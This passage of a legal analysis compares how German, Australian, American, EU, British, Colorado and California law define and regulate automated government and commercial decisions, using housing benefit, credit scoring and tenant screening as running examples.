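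Both codes also require an authority that automates to consider relevant facts that a claimant supplies and the automatic process would miss. Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 relies on similar safeguards instead of the two conditions in section 35a. It requires authorities to check their decision-making algorithms regularly and to offer non-digital advice and hearings.

The penalty for breaking section 35a is mild. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, scholars generally think that a decision automated without permission is unlawful but remains in effect until somebody overturns it, and that a court may disregard the breach as a procedural error. A tenant who received the correct amount from an unauthorised program may therefore gain nothing by complaining. The agency cannot repair the decision afterwards and has to start new proceedings. If the machine also exercised discretion, the flaw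 is substantive and may make the decision void.

### A decision that nobody made

An Australian dispute about a form letter raised the question of whether a decision requires a mental process. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, which he asked it to cancel. An officer typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The letter, sent in December 2014, said the office would accept A$839,115.43 by the end of January and described the sum as "inclusive of" interest. The officer had not read it and had not meant to say anything about cancelling interest. Pintarich borrowed the money, partly because of the letter, and paid on time. In 2016 the tax office decided to cancel only a small part of the interest.

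In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power in 2014 and could not use it again. All three judges of the Federal Court of Australia read the letter as he had, as a promise that the payment would settle everything, but he still lost. Judges Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so there had been no decision. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such a mix-up unlikely to happen often.

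Judge Kerr dissented. He observed that computers were already making decisions in bulk for several departments, so an idea of decision-making that depended on human thought was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practice and whether outsiders would take the result for a decision. The officer had the authority to cancel the interest and was doing his job. If an agency could disown a letter because its officer had privately meant something else, nobody could rely on its letters. Kerr also doubted that such cases would stay rare as people and software shared more of the work.

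Kerr's test is the better one for a scope rule. The majority was deciding whether an agency had used up a power, and it warned that its general account of decisions might not suit every issue. If its test were used to set scope, a law on automated "decisions" might not cover outputs that no human had thought about, which are the ones that most need covering. The American bill of 2022 has the same ambiguity. Cavello notes that the bill never defined "decision", which could mean a psychological process or an outcome with consequences, and thinks the wording may need another look now that AI agents carry out actions for their users. Legislators can avoid the problem by stating that a system's output counts as a decision.

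### Australia's statutes and its unfinished reform

Some Australian statutes already do this. Kerr cited section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which allows a computer program to make decisions that count as the agency's own. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for departments that want new legislation drafted, treats this as the standard method. Under this method, a statute must expressly authorise a system to make administrative decisions under it. The statute must also nominate someone by position, usually a minister or the head of the agency, who bears ultimate responsibility and is taken to have made the decision.

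The Office of Parliamentary Counsel defines automated decision-making broadly, to include recommendations, summaries and data matching, but requires express authority only for a system that makes the decision. Under its approach, a department may propose to automate discretion, which section 35a forbids outright. The department must seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department, and Senate committees will look at whether the software would apply fixed criteria to cases that deserve individual consideration. The Office considers technique last, as a source of "additional considerations" if the system uses AI.

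Australia has no general law on automated decision-making by government. In 2023 a royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful scheme of automated debt recovery, recommended that the government consider reforms to create a consistent framework. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation held from November 2024 to January 2025 and describes the framework as still under consideration. In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead the framework's development (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes the bill's main requirements as disclosure of where agencies use automation, human override for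 high-risk decisions and a fast right to review.

A dispute over care for older people shows what such a law would address. An algorithm in the government's Integrated Assessment Tool helps determine how much support a person receives, and assessors could not override its result even when they disagreed. Aged Care Guide reported that reviews had changed or set aside 132 assessments and affirmed 92, while other requests ended without a ruling on the merits. The Senate then passed a bill to let assessors overrule the tool when they think it has understated someone's needs, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The minister, whose party had opposed the bill, promised that the government would introduce its own mechanism (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). Chaney complains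 that the resulting fix covers only "clearly incorrect" cases. The Senate's bill would move the tool from the right of the grid towards the left without changing how the software works.

### The American debate over delegation

American law has no equivalent of section 35a, and scholars disagree about whether existing doctrine limits what agencies may hand to algorithms. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, examined systems built on hand-written rules. Programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, and one resulting screen had case workers ask food stamp applicants whether they were beggars. American agencies normally have to consult the public before making a rule, and give people notice and a chance to be heard before deciding their cases. A programmer who mistranslates a policy changes the rule without consultation, and the system then applies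 it to thousands of people who never learn of the change. Citron concluded that the agency had in effect delegated its rule-making power to programmers. She recommended, among other things, that agencies not automate decisions that depend on open-ended standards, which is close to the German position.

*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) reached a more permissive conclusion about machine learning. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may give an agency power only with an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Coglianese and Lehr argued that algorithms meet this requirement unusually well, because a learning algorithm cannot run until somebody has stated mathematically what it should optimise. Courts are warier of delegation to private parties, who may use public power for their own gain, but an algorithm has no interests of its own. On this account, an official who adopts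 an algorithm is using a sophisticated tool and remains the decision-maker. To decide whether a procedure is fair, American courts weigh what a person stands to lose, the risk of error and the burden of further safeguards, and an accurate algorithm can do well on that test.

The point about optimisation is weaker than it seems, because the mathematics requires a precise goal but not necessarily the one the legislature set. DWP's housing benefit model, for instance, had a precise goal that was narrower than the councils' duty. The comparison with an instrument also depends on how officials use the software. It fits a score that an official weighs with other evidence much better than a program that stops payments automatically.

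*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) shifted the argument from legality to legitimacy. Legislatures give agencies wide powers because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to individual cases. An agency that hands its judgement to software it does not understand gives up the expertise and flexibility that justified those powers, even if no court would strike this down. Calo and Citron want agencies to choose technology that strengthens those qualities. Technique still matters somewhat in their argument, since an agency is more likely to understand a short list of rules than a neural network.

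### Whether lawful delegation is safe delegation

Administrative law gives a good reason to care about delegated authority, but it is a poor measure of danger. Section 35a does not address whether a program works once a legislature has authorised it. A coding error harms tenants just as much whether or not a statute authorises the program. The bar on discretion does not depend on how serious a decision's effects are either. A bound decision can deprive someone of her home, while an agency may have wide discretion over something as minor as the wording of a reminder.

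Defenders can reply that authorisation comes before use, when a legislature can still ask about testing and appeals and refuse consent if the answers are poor. The requirement is therefore a useful checkpoint, but only if someone asks those questions. Senate hearings showed that the aged care tool went into use without a trial.

Formal rules about delegation also tend to miss real authority. All three systems in the left-hand column of the grid fall outside section 35a because an official signs the decision. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that German law places few restrictions on decision support, although officials may come to accept its suggestions uncritically and stop using the discretion the law gave them. The software then holds the real authority, as it did with the overloaded benefits officer. Courts can object when an official merely adopts somebody else's conclusion, but a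 tenant would first have to prove that this happened in her case.

These doctrines also bind only public bodies. A private landlord who rejects an applicant because of a score is not using power delegated by a legislature, so nobody can ask which statute allowed him to pass it on. An authority-based law for companies needs a different basis, such as the effect on the applicant or the company's use of her personal data. Australia's new duty to describe automated decision-making in privacy policies, which HSF Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025) dates from 10 December 2026, is based on the use of personal data. Richardson wrote her definitions for government but thinks they can also apply to private bodies. They can, because we can ask what part a machine played in a landlord's decision just as we can for a council's. But the landlord's duties would have to rest on a legislature's judgement about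 risk, namely that losing a home matters enough to regulate.

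## GDPR Article 22 and decisions taken solely by machine

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It binds companies as well as public bodies because it applies to the use of personal data, so an applicant in the EU may be able to rely on it if a private landlord's software turns her down. The rule's core wording goes back to the 1970s.

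### From a French statute to Article 22

France passed its data protection law in January 1978, after an outcry over a government plan to link citizens' files through a single number. Under Article 2, a court could not base a decision involving an assessment of human behaviour on automated processing that produced a profile of the person. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for such a decision. Article 3 gave people a right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

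Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive spread the weaker of the two French rules across Europe. It covered significant decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate "certain personal aspects", such as a person's creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. While the directive was still a proposal, the European Commission warned that a computer's output looks objective and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight, abdicating his responsibility. A decision-maker who does this has formal authority but no real authority, yet the word "solely" appeared to exclude such cases because a human had still taken the decision.

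The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018, and its Article 22 no longer requires the processing to evaluate anyone. It refers to automated processing "including profiling". A fixed-rule program that compares a tenant's income and rent with a legal formula does not assess her character, so an agency could have argued that the 1995 wording did not cover it. That argument is much weaker under Article 22. In joint guidelines of 2018, the EU's data protection authorities gave the example of speeding fines issued purely on camera evidence, which are automated decisions even when they involve no profiling.

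### The elements of the rule

Article 22 first requires a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but under one of its recitals a decision may include a "measure", and the EU's Court of Justice reads the term broadly. Europe has therefore avoided the problem in the Australian tax case, where a letter that no official had thought about was held not to be a decision.

The decision must also be based solely on automated processing. According to the data protection authorities, a decision can meet this condition even if a person formally takes part in it. They say an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement, and that routinely applying a machine's output without influencing the result does not count as involvement. To count, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

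Finally, the decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The authorities gave granting or denying housing benefit as an example of a legal effect. Refusing a loan may not change the applicant's legal rights, but the GDPR's recitals include the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect.

None of these elements refers to a technique. Recital 15 says that protection should not depend on the techniques used, because organisations could otherwise get round it. Article 22 treats a spreadsheet formula and a neural network alike, so a lawyer applying it does not have to decide whether a regression "infers" anything.

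### Three exceptions and their safeguards

Article 22 permits a solely automated decision in three situations. In the first, the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. Data protection authorities interpret "necessary" strictly, so an organisation cannot rely on this exception if a less intrusive method would work as well. An employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might qualify, while a landlord with twelve applicants probably would not.

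The second exception covers decisions authorised by EU or national law, if that law contains suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly rely on this exception, which is why Norway's government, also subject to the GDPR, wants an explicit statutory basis for automated housing benefit decisions. National law can also distinguish between techniques. In 2018, France's Constitutional Council, reviewing the French rules, held that an administration may not base an individual decision exclusively on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the administration's control and approval. A French agency may therefore find it easier to automate a bound calculation than to have a model that keeps learning make the decision, although Article 22 itself treats the two alike.

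The third exception, explicit consent, is of little use to a benefits agency. According to the GDPR's recitals, consent is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly when the other party is a public authority.

If an organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law sets the safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data. An organisation may therefore delegate the initial decision to a machine, with a human available afterwards to anyone who asks.

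### A credit score that counts as a decision

Until 2023, a company that only supplied scores could argue that Article 22 did not apply to it because someone else made the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit information agency, argued this in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only provided information to its business partners, who made their own decisions about contracts.

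OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ then sued the authority, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, here the probability that a person will meet future payments. SCHUFA produced that probability automatically, and nobody disputed that doing so was profiling. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that lenders "draw strongly" on the score and that a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore affected OQ significantly, even though SCHUFA itself had not refused her credit.

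The Court supported this reading by considering the alternative, in which the score is only preparation and the lender's refusal is the only decision. SCHUFA would then owe nothing under Article 22. OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because the GDPR's right to information about the logic of an automated decision can be used only against whoever makes the decision. She could ask the lender, but the lender generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The Court called this a gap in legal protection and held that producing a score is an automated decision when a third party draws strongly on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. It left the German court to determine whether a provision of German law on scoring validly authorised the practice.

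*SCHUFA* moved Article 22 from formal authority towards real authority. The lender had the right to decide, but the score usually settled the matter, and the Court attached legal consequences to that fact. This makes the rule harder to avoid but also harder to apply. If a bank refuses 95 per cent of applicants with low scores, the score fits the Court's description. If a second bank reads payslips and refuses only 45 per cent of such applicants, the score matters, but it is hard to say that it settles the outcome. The Court gave no figure for how much influence counts as strong. An agency that supplies both banks using the same formula could therefore be taking decisions about the first bank's customers but not the second's, and it may not know how either bank uses its scores. Developers do not face this uncertainty under a technique-based definition.

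The ruling leaves the treatment of the rows in the housing benefit grid unchanged, because technique is still irrelevant. It changes the columns:

| Authority given to the system | Before *SCHUFA* | After *SCHUFA* |
|---|---|---|
| **It recommends** (three cells) | Not covered, unless the official's approval was a token gesture | Covered if the official draws strongly on the output |
| **It decides unless an official objects** (three cells) | Covered if no official really reviewed the case | Covered in those cases, and also if an official reviewed the case but drew strongly on the output |
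| **It decides and starts or stops the payment** (three cells) | Covered | Covered |

Before the ruling, Article 22 clearly covered only the three cells on the right, and usually covered the three in the middle. It can now cover all nine, depending on how officials behave. Its coverage of the left-hand column is in some doubt when one agency both runs the software and takes the decision, because that agency can explain its own system and the gap that worried the Court is smaller. But the Court's broad reading of "decision" does not require two organisations, and a tenant has the same interest in a real review whoever owns the program.

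Britain's housing benefit reviews resemble the facts of *SCHUFA* more closely, although the ruling does not bind British courts. A council that checks each tenant's papers and often leaves the award unchanged is not drawing strongly on DWP's score when it decides. But the flag might itself be a decision, since software alone selects the tenant for review. It is arguable whether the flag affects the tenant significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. A request for one payslip probably would not meet that threshold, but a demand that regularly leads to suspended rent payments could.

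### What the person can find out

In February 2025, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) addressed what an explanation of a score must contain, after *SCHUFA* had established who had to give one. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too low. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, and years of litigation followed over whether it had complied.

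The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

Suppose the phone company requires 60 points, the customer has 54, and each missed payment in the past year lowers the score by 8 points. The agency could tell her that with one fewer missed payment she would have scored 62 and received the contract. It can produce the same kind of statement for a neural network by running the model again with one fact changed. The agency can therefore meet the duty with either technique, though not equally well. A missed payment lowers everyone's score by the same 8 points in a simple points system,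 but its effect in a neural network may depend on every other fact about the customer. An explanation of the network's result therefore helps her understand her own case, but reveals little about the model.

If a company claims that the disputed information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A member state may not adopt a general rule that trade secrets prevail.

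This right of explanation has roughly the same limits as Article 22, because the GDPR guarantees the information only for automated decisions of that kind. The EU AI Act covers some of the decisions that fall outside those limits. Article 86 of the Act, which applies to most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a significant decision on such a system's output. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so Article 86 can help a tenant whose case an official really did consider. But it applies only if the software meets the Act's definition of an AI system, and a fixed-rule calculator generally does not.

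### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions outside its three exceptions, or allows an organisation to take them until the person affected objects.

The wording favours the second reading. Article 22 says that people "have the right" not to be subject to decisions taken solely by machine, and it appears in the chapter on individual rights, immediately after the right to object. EU legislators evidently knew how to write a prohibition, because on the day they adopted the GDPR they also adopted a directive on data protection in policing, which requires member states to ensure that such decisions are "prohibited" unless a law authorises them. Britain's Data Protection Act 1998 was also a precedent for the second reading. It implemented the 1995 directive by letting people notify a company in writing that it must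 not take such decisions about them.

The structure of Article 22 favours the first reading. When a contract or consent permits an automated decision, the company must provide human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. If Article 22 were only a right to object, a company that met none of the exceptions could automate its decisions without those duties until somebody objected. It would then have lighter obligations than a company with a valid contract or consent, and it is hard to see why legislators would have wanted this.

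In *SCHUFA*, the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies without anyone having to invoke it. This reading is more useful for a scope rule because a right that people had to invoke would protect only those who knew a machine had decided their case, and a tenant who receives a standard refusal letter may not know.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the GDPR in a bill known as the Digital Omnibus. The bill is still under negotiation and is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has already changed the AI Act. Under the proposal, Article 22 would state that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applies. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that this would move away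 from a general ban. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argued in *Beyond Simplification* (2026) that the bill as a whole went well beyond simplifying procedure.

The new opening words would have permitted little by themselves, because a rule that allows something only in three situations forbids the same things as a rule that bans it except in those situations. The Commission's wording would even have helped to settle the old dispute in favour of a prohibition, although it would have removed the language of individual rights, which courts can cite when they interpret exceptions narrowly.

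The larger change was to the contract exception. The Commission wanted it to apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". If a lender receives 200 applications a week, two employees could read them all. Under the strict interpretation of "necessary", this counts against full automation, but under the Commission's wording it would not. The lender would still have to show that it needed a decision on each application, as almost any lender does, but not that it needed a machine to make the decision. An accompanying recital added that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

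In February 2026, the presidency of the Council of the EU, where member states negotiate, deleted the whole amendment to Article 22 in its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). EDRi welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The presidency put an amended Article 22 back in April, which some later accounts of the negotiations omit. According to the Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the new version keeps "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions" and the reference to a right. It leaves the GDPR's three exceptions unchanged and moves the Commission's point about contracts into recital 38.

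That move matters because recitals guide interpretation but do not bind in the way articles do. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), written from a position favourable to deregulation, criticises the Commission for putting much of its GDPR reform in recitals and guidance. Under the present Article 22, the test is whether "the decision" is necessary for a contract. In the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, the test is whether "such processing" is necessary. On its face, the new wording brings back the question of whether the company needed to automate, but under recital 38 the availability of a human does not rule automation out. A court would have to reconcile the draft Article with the recital.

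The next draft, in June, changed neither Article 22 nor recital 38, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating mandate on 21 October, and the Council announced it that day in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the mandate's provisions on personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting but does not mention Article 22. The June wording has therefore probably survived, but it is not yet law. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS, the campaign site that publishes the *Data Privacy Ranking*.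 Until the two institutions agree, the present Article 22 applies, as interpreted in *SCHUFA*.

The negotiators also disagreed about technique. The Commission had proposed a new article on using personal data to develop and operate AI. The presidency dropped it, partly because several member states thought that an article about one technology would contradict the GDPR's technology neutrality. Yet the Council of the EU's May draft keeps another provision that depends on technique. This provision lets developers and operators process sensitive data that ends up in an AI system incidentally, and it uses the definition of an AI system from Article 3(1) of the AI Act.

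This provision uses a technique-based definition of AI to grant a permission, so a company with a borderline regression model would prefer to show that the model is AI. This reverses the usual incentive, which under the AI Act is to show that the model is not AI.

### Britain's looser rule with a clearer test

Britain kept Article 22 in its domestic version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026, an organisation may take a significant decision by solely automated means on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. Article 22 had allowed such decisions only under three exceptions.

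A modified form of the old restrictions still applies to decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data. The organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that makes the decision necessary or permissible. This affects many benefits decisions. A housing benefit award based only on income and rent falls under the looser rule, while one that also depends on the tenant's disability may fall under the stricter one, even if the same program calculates both.

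For every significant decision taken solely by machine, the organisation must tell the person about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards resemble those in the EU's Article 22, but they now provide most of the protection because the law forbids fewer decisions.

The 2025 Act is clearer than the GDPR about which decisions it covers. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A company therefore cannot avoid the rules just by having an employee click "approve". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling was used to reach the decision. The Act does not list what makes involvement meaningful, but guidance on AI from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, gives some criteria. Reviewers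 should take an active part and not routinely apply recommendations. They should weigh each recommendation against other factors, and they need the authority and competence to go against it.

Britain has sensibly combined a scope rule that is harder to evade with lighter consequences for the systems it covers. Covering a harmless system is less of a burden when its owner only has to send a notice and offer a review, so a legislature can reasonably draw the boundary more broadly. The weakness is Article 22D, which lets a minister declare, by regulations approved in Parliament, that certain kinds of human involvement do or do not count as meaningful. A future government could use this power to bring more decisions with token reviews under the rule, or to exempt them, without a new Act.

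### Decisions that Article 22 leaves out

Article 22 applies only when a system uses personal data and makes a decision about an individual, and many harmful systems do neither. If software refuses a grant to a housing company, the company has no rights under the GDPR, although its tenants may suffer. An AI agent that pays the wrong contractor causes a loss without making a decision about a person in the sense Article 22 requires.

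Article 22's focus on individuals also makes it hard to deal with patterns. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 2 per cent of tenants in general and 6 per cent of those who take in lodgers. Each tenant can contest her own refusal, but she cannot see from her own file that the rates differ. Article 35 is better suited to finding the difference, because it requires organisations to assess the impact of high-risk processing in advance, including systematic and extensive evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions. The provision covers evaluation "based on" automated processing, without the word "solely", so adding a human reviewer does not remove the duty.

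An organisation that reads "solely" literally can still argue that Article 22 does not cover any decision a person has approved. An official who spends 20 seconds on each file can approve 1,260 in a seven-hour day. If her approval were enough, an agency could take all of those decisions out of Article 22 by paying one salary. *SCHUFA* and the guidelines make this argument much weaker, and national courts have begun to reject it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than symbolic.

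The court's reasoning shows why the burden of proof matters. Uber could see how long anyone had spent on the drivers' files and what the reviewers had been told, but the drivers could not. The GDPR generally requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply. A tenant would be in a much worse position if she had to prove that the official who signed her refusal never really considered it.

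## Colorado and California on replacing or influencing a decision

From 1 January 2027, Colorado and California will regulate what both call automated decision-making technology (ADMT). Colorado's law covers software that influences a decision about a person. California's regulations cover software only if it replaces or substantially replaces the human decision-maker, which is similar to the GDPR's test of a decision based solely on automated processing. Neither state limits its rules to software that uses a particular technique, although one of Colorado's exceptions depends on technique.

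### The law Colorado repealed

Colorado's legislature first regulated this area in 2024 through Senate Bill (SB) 24-205, which covered "high-risk artificial intelligence systems". Like the EU AI Act, the bill defined AI by whether a system infers its outputs. An AI system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision, for example about a job or a loan, or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A factor was substantial if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. The law's scope therefore depended on technique, authority and a list of uses. An employer could argue that the law did not cover software that applied only hand-written rules, however much authority that software had.

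The law never took effect. Legislators had postponed its start to 30 June 2026, and on 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block it. According to National Law Review (2026), xAI argued that the provisions on algorithmic discrimination would violate the right to free speech by making developers rework their models' outputs to suit the state's views. It also claimed that the law was too vague, burdened interstate commerce and denied equal protection. On 24 April, the US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines because legislators might replace the law. A magistrate judge put enforcement on hold on 27 April.

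Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to the bill history in Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The lawsuit has continued. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, reported on 3 December that enforcement would stay on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. xAI's free speech claim looks weaker against the new Act, which drops the provisions xAI objected to and mostly requires disclosure. xAI has also challenged a California law requiring disclosure about AI training data. A district court refused to suspend that law while the case continued, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

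The legislature changed the duties as well as the definition:

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology** | Machine-based systems that infer how to generate outputs | Technology that processes personal data and uses computation |
| **Part in the decision** | Makes it, or is a substantial factor in making it | Is more than a de minimis factor, and affects the outcome |
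| **Areas of life** | Education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, essential government services, legal services | The same, without legal services |
| **Main duties** | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, risk-management programmes, impact assessments, disclosures | Documentation, notices, explanations, correction of data, human review on request |

Legislators dropped duties including reasonable care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). Under the new Act, a developer must give deployers documentation on a system's uses, training data and limits. A deployer must notify people before using the system and explain an adverse outcome within 30 days. It must then let the person correct wrong data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", obtain human review.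 Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 a company will usually have 60 days to fix a violation.

The 2024 law probably did not cover a landlord who screens tenants with a fixed formula, but the new law may. Even then, his duties would be lighter than those the 2024 law would have placed on a landlord using a machine-learning model. Anyone comparing how the two approaches worked will have to separate the effects of covering more kinds of technology from the effects of imposing lighter duties.

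### From "assist" to "materially influence"

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output "used to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The definition covers both a neural network that scores job applicants and a program that calculates a benefit from fixed rules. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, draws attention to the three verbs, since a tool that only assists a decision also qualifies.

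The decision must also be consequential, meaning that it concerns a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in a "covered domain". The seven domains are education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. A worse price can also count if it is likely to prevent someone from getting access. The definition covers an "action" as well as a decision, so a company cannot easily escape it the way the Australian tax office did with its form letter, by showing that nobody reached a conclusion.

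Legislators then removed nine groups of activities from the definition. Some, such as narrow procedural tasks that produce no inference about anyone, resemble the exemptions in Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act. Another covers technology used for fraud prevention. If Colorado's Act applied in Britain, DWP could use this exclusion for its model that flags benefit advance requests with a high risk of fraud, even if a flag delayed a payment. The exclusion depends on the software's purpose, regardless of its technique or authority.

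It is less clear whether the Act protects a tenant claiming a housing benefit from a public agency. Public benefits are a covered domain, but a deployer must be a "person doing business in Colorado", and an agency could argue that it is not one. A private contractor that ran the software and made the decisions would find that harder to argue.

The duties apply only to "covered ADMT", which is ADMT used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output must be a "non-de minimis" factor in the decision (one large enough to matter), and it must also affect the outcome, for example by constraining, ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

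Suppose a landlord buys a score for each applicant. If he never opens the report, the score is not a factor. If he refuses someone because of both a low score and a poor reference, the score was a factor and affected the outcome. The difficult case is a landlord who reads the low score but would have refused because of the reference alone. He can argue that the score changed nothing, but the Act's list of ways to affect an outcome ends with "meaningfully altering how" a decision is made, so a court could find it enough that the score changed how he decided.

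### Spreadsheets and chatbots

According to Byte Back (2026), a law blog, the Act excludes sixteen kinds of technology from its definition of ADMT. Most, such as firewalls and web hosting, are infrastructure. The Act excludes spreadsheets only if they require human analysis and do not use machine learning, large language models or foundation models (large models trained for many purposes).

A hiring spreadsheet that adds up points for experience and qualifications using a formula the employer wrote is exempt if a manager studies the totals. If the same spreadsheet automatically emails a rejection to everyone below 60 points, it is not exempt, because it needs no human analysis. If a machine-learning add-in derived the points from past hires, the spreadsheet is not exempt even if a manager studies the totals just as carefully.

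The exception therefore contains an authority-based condition and a technique-based one, and like the EU's definition it leaves unclear whether regression counts. This matters less than in the EU, because a spreadsheet outside the exception triggers duties only if it materially influences a decision. The exception also depends, oddly, on the type of product. An employer who moves the first spreadsheet's formula into a web application loses the exception, although the formula and the manager's work stay the same.

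The Act excludes technology, such as a chatbot, that communicates with consumers in ordinary language to inform them, answer questions, make recommendations or generate content, if two conditions hold. First, nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the tool for use in a consequential decision. Second, the tool has an acceptable use policy that forbids using its content in such a decision.

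These conditions let the supplier of a general-purpose chatbot avoid a developer's duties when customers misuse its product, but they should not protect the customers. A recruiter who pastes applications into the chatbot and asks for a ranking intends to use it in a consequential decision, even if the supplier's policy forbids that use. The Act refers to intention "by a person" without limiting it to the developer, though a recruiter might argue that only the supplier's intention counts. If the recruiter's intention also counts, the same chatbot may be covered when it ranks applicants but is excluded when it explains a job advert to them.

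### California's test of replacement

California's rules are regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, software is ADMT only if a business uses it to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A business substantially replaces a person if it uses the software's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For human involvement, a reviewer must:

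- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

All three conditions are necessary. If a manager understands a score and can overrule it but looks at nothing else about the applicant, she does not satisfy the second condition, so the software is ADMT. None of the conditions depends on how often the reviewer disagrees with the software. A manager who analyses every file keeps the software outside the regulations even if she agrees with it 99 times in 100. Under the EU's *SCHUFA* ruling, the same software could count as making the decisions if she draws strongly on its scores.

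Colorado's Act has a similar concept, "meaningful human review", which requires a trained reviewer who has authority to override the decision, considers the primary evidence and does not default to the output. People in Colorado can request this review as a remedy after an adverse outcome, whereas in California proper review before a decision takes the software out of the regulations. Byte Back notes that the Colorado Act's definition of "materially influence" does not address the human's role.

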